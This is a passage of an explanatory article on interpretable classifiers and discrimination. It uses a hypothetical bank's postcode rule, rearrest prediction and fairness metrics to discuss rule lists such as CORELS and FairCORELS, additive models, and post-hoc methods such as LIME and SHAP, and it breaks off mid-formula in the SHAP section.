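# Interpretable classifiers and discrimination: how a decision is explained and whether explaining it reduces unfair treatment

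## What an interpretable classifier is and what discrimination means

A classifier is a procedure that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applicants into "approve" and "refuse", employers use them to screen candidates, and courts in the United States use them to sort defendants by their risk of rearrest. Usually a computer works out the procedure from records of past cases, and the result can range from a handful of rules to a formula with millions of numbers. An interpretable classifier is one whose own rules or weights a person can read and follow from input to decision.

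Many people who ask for interpretable classifiers want them as a safeguard against discrimination. Lipton (2016) explained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that accuracy figures give little assurance that a classifier does not discriminate by race, so demands for fairness often become demands for interpretable models. Researchers dispute whether this safeguard works.

### A loan decision

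A hypothetical bank records three facts, called features, about each applicant: income, late payments over the past year, and postcode. Its classifier has three rules: it refuses anyone who made more than two late payments, anyone whose income is below 20,000, and anyone whose postcode is on a list of districts where many past borrowers defaulted. It approves everyone else.

These rules do not use sex or ethnicity, and this bank does not record them. Both are protected features, meaning that the law or ethics forbids basing the decision on them. But in many cities people of the same ethnicity live near one another, so a postcode carries information about ethnicity. This makes postcode a proxy, which is an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected one.

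A proxy may not look suspicious. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) notes that most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race, yet age and criminal history correlate with race in all the datasets Rudin has worked with. A bank also can't drop every proxy, because a feature like income probably carries some information about ethnicity but is also a good reason to refuse a loan.

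### Reading a classifier, or explaining it afterwards

Anyone who has the bank's three rules can work out its decision on any applicant. If the bank replaces them with several hundred decision trees (branching chains of yes-or-no questions) that vote on each application, nobody can follow the process from input to decision, and the model is what the field calls a black box. Rudin points out that secrecy has the same effect. If the bank kept its three rules to itself, its customers would be just as unable to work out its decisions.

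Black-box decisions are usually explained post hoc, by a separate method that runs after the decision is made. Often the method builds a simpler model that imitates the black box. The widely used tools LIME and SHAP give each feature a number for its share in the decision.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the classifier does. A post-hoc explanation can match a classifier's outputs and still misdescribe how it produces them. In the rearrest example, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitation model that uses race could reproduce the original predictions fairly well. It would yield explanations such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", which would be false because the original model has no race feature.

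Rudin makes this charge against the news organisation ProPublica. Its journalists claimed that COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in US bail and parole decisions, was racially biased, based partly on their own linear model, which included race. Rudin's criticism is sound, but it applies only to the claim that COMPAS itself uses race. Black and white defendants could still receive different scores through age and criminal history, and even a model with no race feature can produce an unjustified gap.

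Explanations also differ in how much they cover. The list of three rules describes the whole loan classifier, while a letter that reads "we refused your application because your income is below 20,000" describes one decision. The letter is accurate but does not mention the postcode rule, and a thousand such letters to low-income applicants would not reveal it either.

The problem is worse with opaque classifiers, because an explanation of one decision may hold only for very similar cases. Lipton gives the example of a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that would most influence the output if they changed. Moving a single pixel may produce a quite different map. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argued that most methods then available produce, at best, "locally reliable but globally misleading" explanations.

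### Lipton's tests, and why nobody agrees on a measure

What does it take for a person to be able to "read" a classifier? Lipton separated three things that people had been running together.

The strictest sense of interpretability is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the features of a case and the classifier's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the decision. The bank's three rules pass this test easily, but three thousand rules would not. Lipton left "reasonable" open because it is subjective. Decision trees complicate the test because a tree may contain thousands of questions but apply only a dozen to any one case, so a person could follow each decision without understanding the whole tree.

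Decomposability means that each part of the model (each input, parameter and calculation) has its own intuitive explanation. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered features lack this property, however simple their arithmetic. An intuitive reading can also be wrong. In a linear model of flu risk, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Someone reading only that weight could draw opposite conclusions from two models of the same disease. The weight on a suspected proxy can similarly mislead someone checking for discrimination.

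Algorithmic transparency concerns whether anyone understands how training produced the procedure from the data. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges on a unique solution. Lipton wrote that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, offered no comparable guarantee.

No family of classifiers passes all this automatically. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules. (Human decision-makers do badly too. A loan officer can give reasons, but those are post-hoc explanations, and the process that produced the decision may differ from the one that produced the reasons.)

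Ten years later there is still no agreed measure of interpretability. One reason is that a model can do well on one test and poorly on another, so a single score would have to trade one against the other. Another is that interpretability may depend on the audience. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) reports the view of Zhou and Danks that interpretability exists only for a specific audience, such as engineers, users or the people affected by the decisions, each with different goals, and is not intrinsic to a model. Rudin likewise holds that what counts as interpretable depends on the domain and that no all-purpose definition is possible, though for tabular data a small number of features is often a useful sign, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

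Researchers who need to measure interpretability therefore count parts of the model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa et al. (2026) counted non-zero weights in linear models and nodes in trees. They compared models only within the same family, because there is no established way to tell whether forty weights are harder to understand than forty nodes. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes a general definition but acknowledges that checking it directly is computationally intractable. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Of the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as the same thing. A bank that calls its classifier interpretable therefore tells people little unless it also says who can understand the classifier and which of Lipton's senses it means.

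### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in US law, means treating someone worse because of a protected feature. The rule "refuse if the applicant is a woman" would be a clear example. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in US law, occurs when a rule that looks neutral produces worse outcomes for a protected group without justification. The bank's postcode rule may be an example, depending on whether the bank can justify it.

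US employment law prohibits both forms and, according to National Law Review, applies to AI hiring tools as it does to any other selection procedure. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact on a group must show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the US agency that enforces these rules. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows worries that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

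An explanation therefore matters at different stages in the two kinds of case. To establish direct discrimination, a complainant needs to know whether the protected feature played a part in the decision, which depends on how the decider or classifier works. A case of indirect discrimination starts from a gap in outcomes between groups. How the classifier works matters later, when the bank or employer has to justify the rule that produced the gap. It will struggle to do this if it cannot say what its classifier measures.

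### Measuring outcomes across groups

Suppose 100 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for a loan. In each group, 60 applicants satisfy the rules on income and late payments. None of those 60 in group A live in a listed district, but 18 of the 60 in group B do, so the bank approves 60 applicants from group A and 42 from group B.

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here 0.60 and 0.42. The ratio of the two is

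0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70.

Under a long-standing US rule of thumb, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (80 percent) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Group B would have needed 48 approvals to reach that threshold.

The guidelines cover employment, so the loan example uses their measure but is not governed by them. They may also not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. According to National Law Review, the EEOC's published agenda projected final action on rescinding their interpretive portions in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that rescinding the guidelines will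 not end liability for disparate impact.

Statisticians have other measures, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the two best known. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, and the bank fails it by 18 percentage points. Equalized odds requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay (the true positive rate) and also among people who would not (the false positive rate).

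If 50 people in each group would have repaid, and the bank approved 45 of them in group A and 30 in group B, the true positive rates are 0.9 and 0.6, so the bank fails this test as well. If instead the 60 people approved in group A and the 42 approved in group B were exactly those who would have repaid, equalized odds would hold perfectly, but the ratio of selection rates would still be 0.70. Whether the bank has done anything wrong in the second case depends on whether one takes the difference in repayment as given or regards it as the product of earlier injustice.

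Individual fairness means that similar people should receive similar decisions. It does not rely on group averages, but someone must first decide who counts as similar, and in particular whether two applicants with equal incomes but different postcodes do.

Group measures need many decisions to be reliable. If six of ten applicants are approved in one group and four of ten in another, the ratio is 0.67, well under the four-fifths threshold, but one more approval in the second group would raise it to 0.83. Even if every applicant had an even chance of approval, two groups of ten would differ by two or more approvals about half the time by luck alone. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, ran simulations and found that the rule often indicated adverse impact when the underlying populations did not differ at all. The federal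 guidelines allow for this by discounting differences that rest on small numbers. Ferrara adds that the problem grows as auditors divide people more finely, such as by race, sex and age together, and recommends replacing the fixed cut-off with statistical tests that adapt to the size of each group.

An explanation, by contrast, usually concerns one decision. A refused applicant from group B might get a letter that names her postcode as the reason. Even if the letter is faithful to the classifier, she cannot tell from it whether the bank discriminates, because that also depends on the decisions about the other 199 applicants. Deepak P, Sanil V and Jose argue in *On Fairness and Interpretability* that people can assess interpretability one decision at a time, but assessing fairness requires looking well beyond individual decisions. The ratio of 0.70, in turn, does not show which rule produced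 it.

Auditors can partly close this gap by pooling explanations. Ferrara proposes training a second classifier to predict each person's group from the explanations alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the original classifier is using different grounds for different groups, directly or through proxies. The method requires many explanations and a record of everyone's group, which a single applicant doesn't have.

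### What people expect explanation to do

Much of the research literature passes over these differences. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, searched for articles from 2016 onwards that connect explanation with fairness. They cut 1,003 records down to 122, followed citations from those, and ended with 175 articles. Then they extracted the claims and grouped them into seven types. Explanation, according to one or another of these articles,

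- helps to achieve fairness, of no specified kind;
- lets people report whether a classifier is fair by some formal criterion;
- lets people find the sources of unfairness;
- lets people reduce it;
- informs people's own judgement of whether a system is fair;
- improves people's perception of its fairness;
- lets people adjust a system to notions of fairness that no formula captures.

The opening claim is too vague to test, and Deck and colleagues criticize it. An auditor can count approvals without any explanation, which undercuts some authors' claim that explanation is a precondition of fairness. Explanation does not guarantee fairness either, though others write as if it did, because a bank can publish an unfair rule. The remaining claims describe tasks that differ considerably in difficulty.

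The most common aim is to show that a classifier is unfair, typically by checking how much weight an explanation method gives to the protected feature. In the loan example, the correct weight is zero because the classifier has no ethnicity feature, yet the ratio is still 0.70. Deck and colleagues stress that a low weight on the protected feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal selection rates. When groups differ in their average repayment, a bank that wanted equal rates might have to use ethnicity on purpose.

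Explanations are more useful for detecting discrimination when comparing selection rates doesn't reveal it. Ferrara describes a classifier that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel and the selection rates match. Only someone who examines how the classifier works, or a faithful explanation of it, will notice the unequal treatment.

To find the cause of a gap, an analyst needs both the rules and the numbers. Reading the three loan rules and counting how many people in each group fail each one identifies the postcode list as the cause. The methods in the survey are often narrower. Many search for pairs of people who differ only in the protected feature and receive different decisions. They would find none at this bank, because two applicants who differ only in ethnicity always get the same answer. By choosing a method, researchers also decide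 what will count as discrimination, often without saying so.

Correcting a classifier requires changing it as well as observing it. Deck and colleagues distinguish the two steps, but many of the articles they read do not. If the bank deletes the postcode rule, approvals in group B rise from 42 to 60. Deleting one rule seldom works this well in real classifiers, because several other features may carry the same information. Deleting a protected feature can even do harm. For example, test scores may predict college success differently for students who could afford to retake the exam and those who could not, and a model that ignores group membership will tend to follow the pattern of the majority.

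Making people feel fairly treated is a different kind of goal, because an explanation can do that whether or not the classifier is fair. Deck and colleagues would prefer that people see a system as fair only when it is. System providers may prefer otherwise, and the survey cites an experimental study by John-Mathews on their incentive to choose the explanation least likely to expose an unfair incident. Lipton had given a similar warning with an example from before machine learning, in which admissions officers often credited their choices to "leadership" or "originality" to hide racial or gender discrimination.

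Deck and colleagues found the same faults across the seven claims: authors were vague, gave no ethical reason for the kind of fairness they chose, or expected more of explanation methods than the methods can deliver. The survey is good evidence of what researchers assert and where their reasoning is weak. It does not measure how often explanations succeed, and its database search dates from September 2022. A newer survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), gives no more reason for optimism about these methods. It argues that post-hoc methods cannot reliably certify a classifier as fair when their users can see only its inputs and outputs, and that explanations can be unfair even when the predictions are not.

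Deck and colleagues ask anyone who claims a fairness benefit to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method improves it, and who benefits. For a proof, an experiment or a court case, this means asking whether a particular person, given this explanation, could tell a classifier that discriminates from one that does not, and whether anyone's decision changed as a result.

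## Classifiers whose rules can be read directly

A classifier whose rules people can read is its own explanation, so they don't have to check whether the explanation is faithful. If explaining decisions exposes discrimination, it should do so most readily with these classifiers. The main kinds are decision trees, rule lists, points-based scorecards and additive models.

### Trees, scorecards and additive models

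Decision trees are usually trained greedily. The computer tries every feature and cut-off, picks the question that best separates past defaulters from past repayers, and repeats this within each branch. It never revises an earlier question, so it can miss a better tree. It can also overlook features that matter only in combination. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, gives the example of a patient whose risk depends on two biomarkers together, when neither predicts anything alone. Some newer programs instead search for the best possible small tree. Their trees are more compact, but Billa et al. found that methods of this kind take significantly longer to train.

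A scorecard gives points for each fact about a case, and the decision depends on whether the total reaches a threshold. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes one that Goel and colleagues derived from New York police records to predict whether officers will find a weapon when they frisk someone. Goel and colleagues began with a statistical model with 7,705 variables, cut it to 98, kept the three with the largest weights and rounded those weights to whole numbers. The resulting scorecard gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge and 1 for sights or sounds of criminal activity.

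An officer can add up the scorecard's points on the street, but rounding them makes the scorecard less selective. With a threshold of one point, it selects over 30 percent of the stops, while a short rule list finds about as many weapons by selecting under 25 percent. Even a simple score can be used incorrectly. Angelino and colleagues mention a public bail score with only nine factors that officials miscalculated in serious criminal cases.

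Additive models are more flexible. The score is a sum with one term per feature, so for the hypothetical bank it would be

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(late payments) + f₃(postcode),

and a standard formula, the logistic function, turns the score into a probability of default. Each f is a curve that a person can plot and look at. The curve for late payments might stay flat up to two and then rise steeply. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that scorecards are a special case of linear models, in which every curve is a straight line, and that linear models are in turn a special case of additive ones.

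The best-known additive model today is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Training starts from a constant prediction. The program fits a very small tree to the remaining errors using income alone and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the model. It does the same with late payments, then with postcode, and repeats the cycle many times. All the small trees that use income add up to the income curve. Finally, the program looks for pairs of features that would reduce the remaining errors and adds a two-way table for each pair it selects.

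An EBM can be read in parts but not as a whole. Across 24 real datasets, Krishnamoorthy counted an average of about 2,300 table cells in a fitted EBM, compared with fewer than 150 components in compact rule-based models. That is too many to work through in one's head, so the EBM is not simulatable in Lipton's sense, though it is decomposable because each curve has a meaning of its own. Someone who suspects the postcode can read its curve to see how much each district adds to the score. The paired tables need checking too, because a model with a flat curve for sex may still use sex in a table that combines it with age.

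### How CORELS finds the best rule list

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order. The first rule that fits a case decides it, and a default applies to any case that no rule fits. The bank's three rules form such a list. Any rule list can be rewritten as a decision tree, and vice versa.

Most programs build rule lists greedily, as they do trees, and so cannot tell how far the result is from the best one available. Angelino and colleagues wrote a program called CORELS that can. It first collects candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male", that apply to enough people in the data. Then it looks for the list with the lowest value of

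R = share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The constant λ is a penalty for length. At λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point.

Among the 200 applicants, the bank's postcode rule refuses 18 who pass the other two rules. Suppose that 10 of them would have defaulted and 8 would have repaid. The bank then makes 8 mistakes about these people with the rule and 10 without it, so the rule lowers the error rate by 2 in 200, or 0.01. CORELS would keep the rule at λ = 0.005 and drop it at λ = 0.02. This calculation does not take into account that all 18 belong to group B.

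With 1,000 candidate conditions and up to ten rules, there are about 10³⁰ possible lists, too many to check individually. CORELS instead builds lists from the top down, one rule at a time, and discards a partial list as soon as it can prove that no completion of it will be the best list.

The main proof depends on the order of the rules. The first matching rule decides a case, so rules added lower down cannot undo a mistake made higher up. Any complete list therefore has a value at least as high as the errors made by its first few rules plus the penalty for those rules. Suppose the penalty λ is 0.005 per rule, and the best complete list found so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5 percent of cases. Its value is 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34.1 percent, every completion will have a value of at least 0.341 + 0.010 = 0.351, so CORELS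 can discard all of them without building any.

Several other bounds shrink the search further:

- Each rule must correctly classify at least a share λ of all cases, since otherwise deleting it would improve the list.
- When two partial lists contain the same rules in a different order, only the more accurate one needs to stay. In the example with 1,000 conditions, this reduces the number of lists to check by a factor of about 360,000.
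- Some people have identical recorded features but different outcomes. Any list must get some of them wrong, so CORELS can count those errors in advance.

The search ends when no partial list is left to extend. By then CORELS has evaluated or ruled out every possible list, which proves that the one it kept is the best. This proof is called the certificate of optimality. In most of the tests, CORELS found the best list within seconds and certified it within about ten minutes. Lowering λ allows longer lists but makes the search much slower. On one set of New York police data, the full search took under a second at λ = 0.04 and almost half an hour at λ = 0.0025.

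The certificate applies only to the past cases in the data, the candidate conditions and the chosen λ. It does not guarantee accuracy on new cases, and it does not measure fairness.

### A rule list for predicting rearrest

Angelino and colleagues applied CORELS to records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years, as 46 percent did. One of the published lists reads:

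1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

A man and a woman who are both 19 and have no prior offences get different predictions only because of their sex. The man fits the first rule, which predicts rearrest. The woman's sex excludes her from the first rule, her age and record from the second, and her record from the third, so she gets the default prediction of no rearrest.

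Anyone who reads the list can see, without statistics or a second program, that it uses sex. It also uses age, which many laws protect in some settings too. But being able to see the rule does not change it, and the 19-year-old man still gets the worse prediction unless someone objects to the rule and has the power to remove it.

Racial disparities are harder to see in the rules. When Angelino and colleagues included race among the features, none of the best lists used it. Yet among people who were not rearrested, the lists wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones, and the gap was similar to the one that started the dispute over COMPAS. A reader could not tell this from the four lines above. The gap probably arises because the list relies on age and prior offences, and black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against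 2.6 for white defendants.

Angelino and colleagues acknowledge that their lists may not be fair and argue that a transparent model is at least much easier to debate. That seems right about sex, because the debate can start from the text of the rule, but it holds for race only after someone has counted the errors for each racial group.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin's 2019 essay is the best-known argument that, for tables of meaningful features, the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. If so, a bank that chooses a black box because it expects better predictions may not get them. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand, from more than 15 years earlier, in which simple models often achieved over 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones.

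The rearrest data fit Rudin's argument, but they support it less strongly than they seem to. CORELS lists classified 66.5 percent of new cases correctly and COMPAS 66.0 percent, and random forests (votes among many decision trees) did not do significantly better. But predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would have been right 54 percent of the time, so none of these methods learned very much, and simple and complex models tend to be about equally accurate when there is little to learn.

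Recent comparisons cover a wider range of problems. Many use AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These studies usually compare classifiers that have readable rules with boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

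The EBM performed about as well as boosted trees on Krishnamoorthy's 24 real datasets, which include credit, marketing and health problems. It averaged 0.908, while two leading boosted-tree programs, LightGBM and XGBoost, averaged 0.909 and 0.908. The compact rule-based models averaged about 0.900, so a bank that insisted on a model short enough to read in full would put about one more pair in a hundred in the wrong order.

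*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) had a similar result for predicting heart disease from survey answers. The EBM scored 0.843, and the best alternatives scored 0.844. The EBM processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one of the opaque models took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

Older and simpler models are less reliable. *XNNTab* (2025) compared single decision trees and logistic regression, a linear classifier, with XGBoost on seven datasets, using a score that averages performance over the classes. On one dataset the tree scored 0.787 and XGBoost 0.815, a difference many users could accept. On another, the tree scored 0.448, XGBoost 0.638 and logistic regression only 0.224.

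Some results go against Rudin's view even for additive models. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, and the paper concludes that an accurate black box with post-hoc explanations is a good combination. But the paper measures how much of the black box's predictive power an explanation preserves, which is not the same as showing a loan applicant the actual rule.

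The most serious challenge comes from tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. They take a new table's labelled rows as input and classify further rows without more training. When the benchmark *TabArena* (2025) appeared, LightGBM was near the top of its ranking. By the end of October 2026, two dozen entries ranked above it in classification, most of them foundation models.

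TabArena uses Elo ratings, a chess system in which a bigger lead means a higher expected share of wins. According to *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), 1,000 points corresponds to a random forest with default settings. For the benchmark's 38 classification datasets, *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,302 points for the EBM, 1,365 for XGBoost and 1,929 for the leading foundation model, LimiX-2. On the usual Elo formula, the EBM should lose to XGBoost on about 59 percent of datasets and to LimiX-2 on about 97 percent.

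Elo scores reflect how often a method wins but not by how much, which the same table measures separately. On average, the best method for each dataset had 22 percent less error than the EBM, 20 percent less than XGBoost and 4 percent less than LimiX-2.

Rudin's claim therefore still holds for boosted trees, at least when they are compared with EBMs on ordinary tables, but it no longer holds in general for the best opaque models. The gap can still be small on individual problems. In the heart survey, a foundation model gained only 0.001 over the EBM, and a lender might or might not find the same. It is also hard to guess which readable model to try. Billa et al. ran seven kinds on 79 classification datasets and found that the EBM had a slight lead, and that no property of the data reliably predicted which of the others would do best.

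All of this evidence comes from tabular data whose columns have clear meanings. Readable rules are harder to write for text and images, because a single word or pixel is seldom a sensible basis for a rule. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) accepts that Rudin's argument is strong but replies that "one cannot replace an LLM [large language model] with a decision tree".

### Choosing among near-equal models

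It is useful when several classifiers are equally accurate, because people can then choose among them. Angelino and colleagues also ran CORELS with only two features, age and prior offences. The best rule list then predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy is again comparable to that of COMPAS.

This list predicts no rearrest for both the 19-year-old man with no record and the woman. The longer list's rule about young men decided his case, though it apparently added very little accuracy overall. Nobody could have learned how little it added by reading the longer list alone. The two-feature list still depends on age and criminal record, the features through which the racial gap arose, so there is no reason to expect it to close that gap.

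Statisticians call the collection of all such models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a given kind of model and a tolerance ε, it contains every model whose error is at most

lowest achievable error + ε.

If the bank's three-rule list is the most accurate available, the list without the postcode rule belongs to the set at ε = 0.01, since it makes two more mistakes in 200. That list also has equal selection rates for the two groups.

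For short lists and small trees, a computer can search the whole set. The program works like CORELS, except that it discards a partial list only if that list cannot come within ε of the best one, whereas CORELS discards any that cannot beat the best. It keeps every complete list that comes within ε. An analyst then calculates the selection rates for each remaining list and looks for the smallest gap. A full search is impossible for larger models, but the analyst can train many versions with different features, settings or random starting points, or have the computer minimise the gap directly while holding the error below a limit.

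Such a search can matter in court. Under US disparate-impact law, an employer that has shown that its procedure is necessary can still lose if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, one that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap. A complainant who finds such an alternative among the near-equal models has a strong argument. If the employer has searched the whole set and found none, it has a fairly good answer, though the search doesn't rule out alternatives among other kinds of model.

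The analyst needs to know each person's group to calculate the gaps, even if the final model never uses it, but the hypothetical bank does not record ethnicity. When an analyst picks the model with the smallest gap out of thousands, part of the improvement is probably luck, so the chosen model needs to be tested on people whose data was not used in the search.

### Training under a fairness limit

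Developers can also build the limit into training. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) introduces FairCORELS, a modified version of CORELS that does this. CORELS records a new best list whenever it finds one with a lower value of R. FairCORELS also requires the gap between groups to be below a chosen limit. The developer picks the measure of the gap, such as statistical parity or equalized odds. Aïvodji and colleagues repeated the search with 60 limits and kept the results that no other result beat on both accuracy and fairness.

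The fairness limit makes the search harder because the program cannot use it to discard partial lists. Later rules cannot correct an early rule's mistakes, but they may close a gap between groups, so the program has to keep extending partial lists that are unfair. Aïvodji and colleagues stopped each run once it had stored four million partial lists, so a list from a run that reached this cap is not proven to be the best.

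Decision trees can be given the same kind of limit. Aïvodji and colleagues also describe an older, greedy approach from 2010, in which Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy changed how a tree's questions are chosen. In one version, a candidate question scores higher for separating the outcomes and lower for separating the protected groups. After the tree is built, their method also switches the decision at selected end points to narrow the gap between groups further.

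Aïvodji and colleagues used two datasets to measure how much accuracy rule lists lose when the gap in selection rates between groups is limited. The first dataset, Adult, comes from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, and sex is the protected feature. Without the limit, an example list was right 82.9 percent of the time and had a gap of 9.1 percentage points. With the limit, accuracy was 80.1 percent and the gap was 1.9 points.

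The two lists show how the gap shrank. The first predicts a low income for nearly everyone who is single. The fairer list does not use marital status, which may have been a proxy for sex. It also predicts a low income for people in professional jobs who work more than 50 hours a week in the private sector. This makes little sense as a guess about earnings, but if most people who work such hours are men, the rule brings the men's selection rate down towards the women's. Readers can ask whether penalising long hours is acceptable because they can see the rule, whereas an opaque model would show them only the smaller gap.

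Accuracy fell much more on the rearrest data, where race was the protected feature. An unconstrained list was right 68.1 percent of the time and had an equalized-odds gap (the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates) of 0.217. With a limit, the gap fell to 0.048 and accuracy fell to 59.1 percent, not far above the roughly 54 percent from predicting "no rearrest" for everyone.

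This list also makes odd predictions. It predicts no rearrest for anyone aged 26 to 45 without a juvenile record, however many offences they have committed as an adult. It therefore predicts that a 50-year-old with two prior offences will be rearrested, but that a 30-year-old with ten, all committed as an adult, will not.

FairCORELS was generally competitive with LAFTR, an opaque neural network trained for fairness, when Aïvodji and colleagues compared the two under the same limits. On Adult, FairCORELS did about as well when the limit was on selection rates and better when it was on error rates. On the rearrest data, LAFTR did better on selection rates, but only FairCORELS found models with very small gaps in error rates. Two datasets are limited evidence, and Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, proves that under certain assumptions a more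 complex classifier can always improve on a simplified one in both fairness and accuracy.

The choice of fairness measure affects the result as much as the choice of method. Aïvodji and colleagues also trained a rule list to predict rearrest under a different requirement, that predictions of each kind be equally reliable for black and white defendants. The list was right 64.5 percent of the time and almost eliminated the difference in reliability between the two groups. Its first rule predicts rearrest for any man aged 18 to 20, because the requirement covered race but not sex.

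## Explanations computed for classifiers that cannot be read

A lender may still prefer an opaque classifier because it predicts better. Suppose the hypothetical bank replaces its three rules with an opaque classifier that gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100, and approves those who score at least 50. An analyst then has to explain each refusal post hoc.

The best-known methods for explaining a classifier that cannot be read are LIME, SHAP, Anchors and counterfactual explanations. None of them requires looking inside the classifier. The analyst feeds in altered versions of the applicant's data, records the scores and derives an explanation from them. But the analyst must choose which alterations to try and whom to compare the applicant with, and these choices can determine whether postcode, or even ethnicity, appears in the explanation.

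### LIME: a simple model of similar cases

LIME shows which features matter to a classifier's decisions about applicants who resemble a given applicant. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, based on the idea that a classifier too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply across a small range of similar cases.

The program makes several thousand randomly altered copies of the applicant and runs the classifier on each. It weights each copy by its closeness to the real applicant and fits a small linear model to the results. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. If f is the classifier, x the applicant and g the small model, LIME looks for the g that minimises

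Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the altered copies z. The term in brackets is the difference between the two models' scores for a copy. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the applicant grows, so a copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37 and one twice as far away has 0.02. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits g to a fixed number of features.

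LIME is good at exposing features that should not affect a decision. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

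The analyst chooses the distance D, the width σ and the number of features. Suppose the bank's classifier takes 20 points off for a listed postcode, but only when income is below 30,000. A refused applicant in a listed district earns 32,000. If σ is small, nearly all the weight falls on copies with incomes above 30,000, so LIME gives postcode a weight of about zero. If σ is large and 40 percent of the weight falls on copies with incomes below 30,000, a listed postcode lowers the score by a weighted average of 8 points, and LIME gives it a weight of −8. The weight of zero is right for this applicant, whose postcode did not lower her score, but it hides a rule that affects people with slightly lower incomes.

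Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear model may also fit badly even close to the applicant. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran LIME on a classifier that predicts income from census records. In the median case, the linear model accounted for only about 55 percent of the variation in nearby scores. LIME also alters the copies at random, so its numbers change somewhat each time it runs.

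### SHAP: dividing up the score

SHAP takes the difference between an applicant's score and the average score, and divides it among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the formula to classifiers by treating features as the players.

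In a simple example, a classifier scores an applicant on two features, income and postcode. Her expected score is 50 when neither is known, 40 when only her income is known, 45 when only her postcode is known, and 20 when both are. Each feature's contribution depends on which one the analyst reveals first, so SHAP averages it over the two orders.

| Order | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 40 − 50 = −10 | 20 − 40 = −20 |
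| Postcode first | 20 − 45 = −25 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| Average | −17.5 | −12.5 |

The two averages add up to −30, which is exactly the drop from 50 to 20. For n features, the value for feature i is

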